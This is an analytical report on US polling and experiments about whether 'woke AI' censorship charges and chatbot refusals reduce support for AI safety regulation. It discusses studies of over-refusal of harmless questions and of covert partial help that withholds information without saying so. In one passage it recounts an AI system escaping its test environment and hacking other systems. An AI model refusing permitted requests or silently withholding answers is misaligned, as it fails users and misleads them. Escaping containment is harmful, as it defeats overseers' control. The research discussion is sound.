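Two weeks after Trump signed his order on "woke AI", YouGov asked 1,073 adult citizens whether they would support or oppose a similar policy. The policy described in YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) would bar AI companies from federal contracts if their models promote diversity, equity and inclusion or other goals that "the government considers ideologically biased". It was supported by 29% and opposed by 46%, while 25% weren't sure. A third of all respondents were strongly opposed.

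| Group | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 9% | 76% | 14% |
| Independents | 26% | 43% | 31% |
| Republicans | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| Trump voters | 56% | 21% | 23% |

A bare majority of Republicans supported the policy, and more than a quarter had no opinion. The partisan divide was much wider than the one Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found over bias reduction 17 months earlier. The comparison is loose, because their question was about a product feature and this one was about a government penalty.

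The wording probably lowered support. A person could want politically neutral models and still object to "the government" deciding what is biased. Many Americans have that worry. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) found that 81% were concerned that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. YouGov also described a ban on companies, which is harsher than the order's condition on the models agencies buy. It left out the order's demand for truthful answers, which few people oppose.

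Party loyalty may explain much of the divide. YouGov put the question in a list of 20 policies, many of them Trump's. The gap in net support (supporters minus opponents) between Republicans and Democrats was 96 points on the AI contracts, 101 on leaving UNESCO and 89 on ending federal regulation of greenhouse gases. It was 22 points on using AI to speed up reviews of new drugs, a less obviously partisan policy. People who had never thought about a chatbot's politics could still recognise "diversity, equity, inclusion" and answer along party lines.

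### What a refusal feels like

Surveys like these measure opinions about refusals in the abstract. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to particular refusals. Their 480 American participants each put eight questions to mock chatbots and rated every reply, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

The questions looked innocent, and the researchers supplied a reason for asking each one. A participant who asked how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip, or might be planning a crime and want to burn the evidence. The chatbot then gave one of five prepared replies:

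- a full answer;
- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information;
- partial help, which gives vague, general information and doesn't mention that anything is missing.

For half the participants, the chatbots fully answered requests with harmless purposes and refused those with harmful ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Every participant saw all four kinds of refusal. The table shows the average change for each kind, compared with a full answer, on a seven-point scale.

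| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

These effects are large. Partial help lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and giving a reason for refusing helped only a little. The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the user's purpose accounted for 0.04%. The strongest predictor of satisfaction was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations, but participants rated both at the same time, so this is weak evidence that meeting expectations caused the satisfaction.

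Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should worry less about detecting bad intentions and more about how a model refuses. But purpose mattered more than their 0.04% suggests, because that figure averages over refusals and full answers. A flat refusal lowered the rating for ethical appropriateness by about 3.1 points when the purpose was harmless and by about 1.7 when it was harmful, so people evidently did care whether the chatbot had refused the right request. The paper reports that people with harmful purposes took refusals worse, but its statistical model includes a term that duplicates others, which makes the separate coefficients misleading. Adding them up reverses that conclusion for flat refusals.

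The experiment's questions also limit what we can infer. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Almost anyone would consider refusing either one an over-refusal, even if the person asking plans to write a misleading advertisement. The experiment is therefore compatible with the polls, because people can be furious when a chatbot refuses such questions and still want it to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb.

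Partial help was the restriction that annoyed participants least, but it also seems to have been the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone worried about censorship. Participants rated these deliberately vague replies slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because many didn't notice that the chatbot was withholding something. This makes partial help close to what Noels and colleagues call soft censorship. Zheng and colleagues didn't test partial help that admits its omissions, as GPT-5's fireworks answer did, or how people feel when they discover that an earlier answer was incomplete.

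All the participants came from one online platform, and the researchers had assigned them purposes to act out. Someone who really needs an answer may react more strongly than a participant playing a role, such as a notary.

### Does irritation become a political view?

Nobody appears to have tested whether being refused by a chatbot changes people's views on AI safety or politics. Zheng and colleagues measured how people reacted to the chatbot, but not their political attitudes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did measure political attitudes, but didn't ask participants whether a chatbot had ever refused them anything.

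The closest evidence suggests that annoyed users behave like dissatisfied customers. A flat refusal lowered people's willingness to use the same chatbot again by three points, and AI Dungeon's players moved to a competitor. Social media offers another hint, since years of complaints about censorship by platforms may have changed some minds but plainly didn't create a majority for fewer rules. In January 2026, only 7% of Americans told YouGov that the major platforms regulate content too strictly, while 56% said they aren't strict enough.

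A user who can't get a poem about Trump has a small grievance, and may see it as part of a larger pattern only after a politician or commentator describes it that way. An experiment could separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of that explanation. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that either helps with a political request they care about or refuses it. Half of each group would then read a short article that calls such refusals censorship, and the other half would read an unrelated article. Afterwards, everyone would answer questions about the company, what chatbots should refuse, and research to prevent severe harms. With about 400 people in each of the four groups, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups, or roughly a third of a point on Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's safety scale.

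The data for a cruder test may already exist. At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked participants which of four kinds of content chatbots should refuse, including false information and triggers for offensive language. Half of the participants had just had requests with harmless purposes refused, and the other half had just had requests with harmful purposes refused. The published results combine the two groups' answers. If the first group wanted fewer refusals than the second, that would be the first direct sign that over-refusal erodes support for the restrictions themselves.

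## Does the censorship charge reduce support for safety regulation and alignment research?

No published experiment appears to have shown randomly chosen people the censorship charge and then asked them about safety policy. The indirect evidence suggests that the charge has done little to reduce voters' support for safety regulation. Republicans, who presumably hear the charge most, are about as likely as Democrats to want safety tests and an off switch for AI. People also seem to mention censorship rarely when they can raise any worry they like. The charge may influence politicians more, but there is less evidence about them.

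### What an experiment would need

A poll can show that someone opposes a safety law without showing whether the censorship charge is the reason. To find out, researchers could give one randomly chosen group a short article arguing that AI companies use safety training to suppress conservative views, and give another group an article about something else. Both groups would then say whether they support:

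- a law that makes developers guard against severe harms and has no rules about what a chatbot may say;
- a law against biased or offensive answers;
- public money for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

Only a drop in support for the first or the third would bear out Paul Christiano's prediction of a backlash against alignment.

Reading one article that makes the censorship charge would probably have a small effect. If it lowered support for a law from 80% to 77%, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group to detect the change reliably, which is more than most polls survey in total. They would also be measuring only the effect of one more exposure to a message that some participants have heard for years. To see whether any change lasted, they would have to survey the same people again weeks later.

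### Republican support for safety rules

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that generally favours stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so the five-point gap between the parties could be due to chance. When voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 77% of Republicans chose the standards.

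These questions made agreement easy. The off-switch question left out how the switch would work. The mandatory standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the alternative made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Support was lower for some plainer proposals, such as federal testing for national security risks, which 59% backed and 23% opposed. Still, oversight won by at least five to two in all eight of AIPI's questions about it.

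A bigger limitation is that the poll can't show whether support would survive the censorship charge. AIPI says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but the sceptics' case it sets out is about lost medical discoveries, small businesses and competition with China, and doesn't mention speech. Support did survive those arguments, which are the ones opponents of frontier safety laws usually make.

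The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on a proposal, shows them arguments for and against it that experts on each side have reviewed, and then asks for a decision. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults about AI that makes important decisions, for example in hiring or healthcare. Majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such AI to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

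The government test would check for "biased decisions" as well as security flaws, so it resembles the Colorado law that Trump later accused of forcing AI to give false answers. The survey began on July 30, 2025, a week after Trump signed his order against "woke AI". At about the same time, YouGov asked whether the government should refuse contracts to companies whose models promote diversity, equity and inclusion, and Republicans and Democrats gave sharply different answers. The surveys asked about different policies, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Republicans dislike a political programme they associate with Democrats more than checks for bias. Some Republicans may also have had bias against conservatives in mind when they supported the test.

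The Maryland surveys also provide a rough before-and-after comparison. Support for the test went from 81% in March 2024 to 79% in August 2025, and support for government audits of AI programs already in use went from 77% to 78%. Between the two surveys, the censorship charge entered the Republican platform and became national policy. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample and their support had fallen by ten points while everyone else's stayed the same, total support would have fallen by about four points. Each survey had a margin of error of about three points, so a collapse in Republican support would have been noticeable, but a moderate fall could have been missed.

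Other pollsters have found similar majorities with different questions. In a Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

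The widest party gap comes from a university survey of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much.

| Poll | What respondents supported | All | Democrats | Republicans |
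|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | A government test before AI makes important decisions | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| Gallup | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
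| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | The view that government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |

The censorship charge could explain part of the Annenberg gap, but so could party loyalty. Respondents were judging the government's record under a Republican president, and a Republican who wanted more regulation might not want to criticise Trump. In the same survey, respondents said whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points.

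Trust in regulators also seems to depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans almost evenly split on whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust it (54% versus 36%, according to The Washington Times, 2026). If the charge had convinced Republicans that AI regulation can lead to censorship, they evidently didn't expect that to happen under a Republican administration.

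### Polls that mention Trump

Some of the most striking figures on Republican opinion come from groups that promote a policy. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that campaigns against overriding state AI laws, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. The site presents this as support for executive action by Trump but doesn't print the question. If the question named Trump, Republicans would have had an extra reason to agree.

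In May 2026 a pollster for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours AI safety legislation, told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan. The voters also chose between two quotations from the administration in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and 71% preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", while 12% preferred David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook". Bessent's wording is much easier to agree with, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of Sacks's actual policy. Another question offered two kinds of mandatory government review, and respondents could reject both only by choosing "neither".

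One question in the ARI poll was much fairer. It didn't mention Trump and offered three approaches to testing the most advanced systems. 71% of respondents chose independent testing required by law, 17% chose voluntary testing by companies, and 12% chose no testing standards.

Answers to the questions that name Trump suggest that Republicans will readily support federal vetting when they think he wants it, even though Jim Jordan's subcommittee had called such inspection censorship. Trump and his allies may therefore have made the censorship charge less damaging to safety testing by taking up testing themselves.

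### When pollsters ask about free speech

Most polls on AI regulation don't cover speech. The free speech group FIRE has run several surveys focused on it, including one of 2,005 registered voters in May 2025. In FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025), 77% think protecting free speech should be the government's main priority when making AI laws, and 74% think protecting people from misinformation is more important than protecting free speech.

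The two figures add up to 151%, so at least 51% of voters agreed with both statements, even though the statements nearly contradict each other. The most likely reason is that each statement names something good, and respondents could agree with it without giving anything up. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, whatever the statements are. When FIRE made voters choose between protecting free speech in politics and stopping deceptive content, 47% chose free speech and 37% chose stopping deception. A researcher could quote the 77% to argue that Americans put speech first, or the 74% to argue the opposite.

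FIRE has also published different numbers for this poll. Its press release reports that 63% agreed with the first statement, not 77%. An article by Jacob Mchangama that FIRE published reports that 41% agreed with the second, not 74%. The higher figures probably include people who agreed only slightly, while the lower ones exclude them. By the lower figures, as few as 4% of voters could have held both views. Many of those who appeared to contradict themselves may therefore have had only weak opinions, which question wording can easily change.

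In a second survey, of 1,000 Americans in January 2026, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and 72% were concerned about the government regulating what people express with it (FIRE, *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation*, 2026). At least 44% must therefore have had both concerns. 92% said it was at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. FIRE's research adviser Sean Stevens concluded that Americans "reject the false choice between regulating AI and protecting free speech".

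That conclusion is plausible, but the question didn't require people to give up anything for free speech, so it can't show how they would choose if a law threatened it. Most of FIRE's questions also concern people who use AI to make political material, such as a fake video of a candidate, and officials who might punish them. They don't cover laws against severe harms or companies that train chatbots to refuse requests. A voter can worry that a politician will use an AI law to suppress satire and still want AI to have an off switch.

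Even on political speech, support for a law depends heavily on how it is described. In the Maryland survey, 80% of respondents and 83% of Republicans would ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Yet most of FIRE's respondents worried that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content. The first question made people think about deception and the second about censorship, although both could describe the same law.

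Pollsters could turn this into a cheap version of the missing experiment by describing one frontier safety law to all respondents and randomly varying the objection that follows. Half would hear that opponents think the law would slow innovation, and the other half that opponents think it would let officials censor AI. If support were lower in the group that heard the censorship charge, that charge would be a more effective argument against the law than the innovation argument its opponents now use.

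### What people worry about unprompted

If the censorship charge had turned many people against safety rules, some of them should mention it when a pollster asks an open question about AI. In March and April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults talking about AI, first asking how they felt about it. The firm's *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) lists the most common worries as a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes.

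Slingshot's list of worries doesn't include censorship. When the firm asked about named companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, most people knew too little to tell them apart. Those with opinions mostly talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and profit. Slingshot published only a summary of the categories, so some respondents may well have complained about biased or censored chatbots, but nothing in the summary suggests that many did. And people who complain of too little regulation aren't objecting to safety rules.

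The Institute for Family Studies let people add comments at the end of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in Republican-leaning states. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report dozens of comments hostile to AI and very few positive ones, though they didn't count the comments by subject. Several respondents accused the survey of favouring the industry. In the comments they quote, respondents call AI a mistake or a danger to children, and none say that it censors conservatives.

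The same survey asked people whether they agreed with statements by well-known figures, without naming the speakers. The least popular statement came from Marc Andreessen's essay *AI Will Save the World*. Only 32% agreed with his claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. By contrast, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. The survey did not include Andreessen's passage on censorship, so its results don't show whether that passage would have been more popular than his claim about moral obligation.

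In focus groups held in July and August 2026, liberals and conservatives used dials to record their reactions as they listened to arguments for and against AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as a general idea, but were more willing to accept specific measures such as federal testing. Some conservative men also worried that rules would bind the United States and not China, but the report lists no conservative objections about speech.

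Conservatives in these groups also didn't find warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei very convincing, though liberals did. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face's. This persuaded many more people that the risks were real. The groups were small and the script argued for safety rules, but the result suggests that conservatives who doubted the danger distrusted the messengers or the evidence, rather than suspecting that safety was a cover for censorship.

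Republicans also don't seem to hold a lasting grudge against OpenAI over ChatGPT's early refusals. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to The Washington Times. Other companies that critics have accused of censorship, including Meta, also had a better reputation among Republicans. Trump's enthusiasm for AI or the companies' looser rules on political answers may explain this.

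Anthropic joined the ranking in 2026, the year Trump called it "woke". Its scores among Republicans and Democrats were one point apart, while most of its competitors were more popular with Republicans. Trump's attack may have lowered Anthropic's standing among Republicans, but nobody can tell without an earlier score.

### Experiments with political messages

Several experiments have tested messages that resemble the charge. The closest is in DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of housing. Each participant discussed the subject with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change the participant's mind without saying anything false.

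Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw no message. The second read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction. The third read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their own political side, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. The fourth read the same warning plus details about Altman's donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

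Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, so the warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (plausible range 16–40%). The warning also lowered the share of people who completely changed their minds from 34% to 22%. The general message about bias had no detectable effect, so people evidently reacted to the idea that the chatbot was against their side. They also argued back more instead of ignoring the chatbot.

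This shows that an accusation of political bias can change how people treat a chatbot. The effect was no weaker among Democrats. But the experiment didn't measure views on safety laws or alignment research, and the warnings attributed the bias to training data rather than to refusals or safety training. The strongest warning also lowered general trust in chatbots by a tenth of a standard deviation. That warning could raise or lower support for regulation, since people who trust chatbots less might want the government to control them more.

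Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say ChatGPT was biased against their party, so the complaint had reached some Republicans by the end of 2025. But DiGiuseppe and Robison note that most people in this group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. The censorship charge is therefore unlikely to have changed most people's views on safety laws.

Berry's Oxford master's thesis, *Valuing Free Speech*, tested whether a single message from party leaders can change opinions about online speech. Berry showed 3,181 Americans fictional tweets attributed to Republican or Democratic Senate leaders, modelled on real calls for unity after the attempt to assassinate Trump in the summer of 2024. Each tweet supported or opposed either stricter online moderation or limits on public speech. The tweets had no consistent or statistically significant effect on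 opinions, although Republicans who read a call for stricter moderation tended to turn further against it.

If a tweet from a party leader can't shift opinions about content moderation, it seems less likely that one would shift opinions about a safety law that only resembles moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch were also surprised to find no clear difference between the parties in Americans' views on efforts to reduce bias in AI. They had expected Republicans to oppose these efforts because Republican leaders had attacked social media moderation as ideological. But Berry's result may not apply to AI laws, because Americans have argued about free speech all their lives, while their opinions on AI laws are new and may be easier to change. Politicians have also repeated the censorship charge for years, and Berry accepts that a sustained campaign might work where a single tweet does not.

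A larger experiment did use messages about AI policy. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. Among people who saw no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The messages changed that figure as follows:

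| Statement | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic: AI and automation will create jobs, and the government will promote them | −2.6 points |
| Balanced: the future is uncertain, and the government will promote them and protect workers | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic: AI and automation will destroy jobs, and the government will protect workers | +6.7 points |

The optimistic statement comes closest to an argument against safety rules, and it had the smallest effect. It worked mainly on people who had been pessimistic about the technology. The effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting change of two or three points, but one of seven points would probably have shown up.

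These statements were about jobs, and a message about censorship might provoke more anger, but it would also have to compete with people's existing worries. The experiment suggests that mentioning harm increases demand for AI regulation more easily than reassurance reduces it. The censorship charge has an advantage over reassurance because it also mentions a harm, though few people seem to have that harm in mind.

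The last experiment tested features of regulation rather than arguments about it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals in December 2025 and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

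People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features, and the United States was among the countries where it was strongest. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences across the seven countries combined. Americans could still be split, because the seven include China and India, where "left" and "right" don't match American party politics.

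None of the proposals included anything about speech. Researchers could repeat the experiment in the United States with a fourth feature, such as whether regulators may set rules about how AI systems answer political questions. If Republicans chose safety-first proposals less often only when those proposals included such rules, that would suggest the charge reduces support for content rules but not for safety laws.

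### Politicians and funders

The censorship charge can affect policy without persuading many voters. Members of Congress listen to donors, activists, company executives and each other, and they have heard the charge in hearings and reports that most voters never noticed. The best surveys of officials are either old or cover people less powerful than members of Congress.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Conservatives began calling ChatGPT "woke" between the two surveys. If this turned some Republican officials against regulation, the effect was too small to offset the wider alarm that ChatGPT caused. But the second survey came before the controversy over Gemini's images and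 the Republican Party's 2024 platform, and local officials have little to do with frontier AI.

State legislators matter more, since they have passed most of the country's AI laws. *How new issues become polarized*, a study based on a survey and cases of legislation, found broad early support for AI policy in both parties, even for more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the newness of the subject, because the parties hadn't yet told legislators what to think and nobody had settled how to define the problem. Rival definitions are among the things that could split the parties, according to the study. The censorship charge is one such definition, since it presents AI rules as a threat to speech rather than a protection from harm.

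Republican leaders have not followed their voters on whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In AIPI's poll, only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states are less likely to support a candidate who favours overriding state laws. Yet Republican leaders in Congress tried to override these laws twice in 2025, and Trump used the censorship charge against Colorado to help justify his own order.

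This doesn't prove that the charge persuaded them. The technology industry wanted the same policy for economic reasons, and a politician may use a popular complaint to defend a decision already made for other reasons. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with more education, higher incomes and senior jobs also put less weight on safety than others did, and the charge played no part in that result. In the Senate, one argument against the moratorium on state AI laws drew on resentment of how technology companies treat conservatives.

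Researchers could test legislators more directly. They could check whether Republicans who publicly complain of AI censorship oppose both frontier safety bills and bills about bias or content, or only the latter, in a state where lawmakers have voted on both. They could also send legislators' offices a neutral summary of a safety bill, add a paragraph about censorship to a randomly chosen half of the copies, and compare the replies. Legislators have less reason than voters to answer honestly, so their votes would be better evidence than their replies.

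No published poll appears to measure whether Americans want more or less money spent on alignment research. The closest is a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% supported federal funding for research that involves AI and 32.2% opposed it. Support was 54% among Democrats, 45% among Republicans and 39% among independents.

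These figures are a poor guide to opinion on alignment research. "Research that involves artificial intelligence" includes using AI to find new drugs and building more powerful models. Someone who fears AI might oppose that funding because they want AI to be safer. The low figure for independents also doesn't fit the idea that the censorship charge lowered support, since the charge should have affected Republicans most.

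A better poll would have to explain alignment, and the wording of the explanation could determine the result. Pollsters might describe it as keeping AI under human control, making AI do what its designers intend, or teaching AI human values. The last description raises Andreessen's question of whose values those are. If pollsters gave each description to a random third of respondents, they would learn whether the public objects to the research or only to some descriptions of it.

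Politicians control research money more directly than voters do. If officials had come to see alignment itself as censorship, alignment research and work on severe risks would have been obvious targets for cuts. But the National Science Foundation's known grant cancellations largely spared alignment research, and the American and British AI safety institutes kept most of their work on severe risks after they were renamed.
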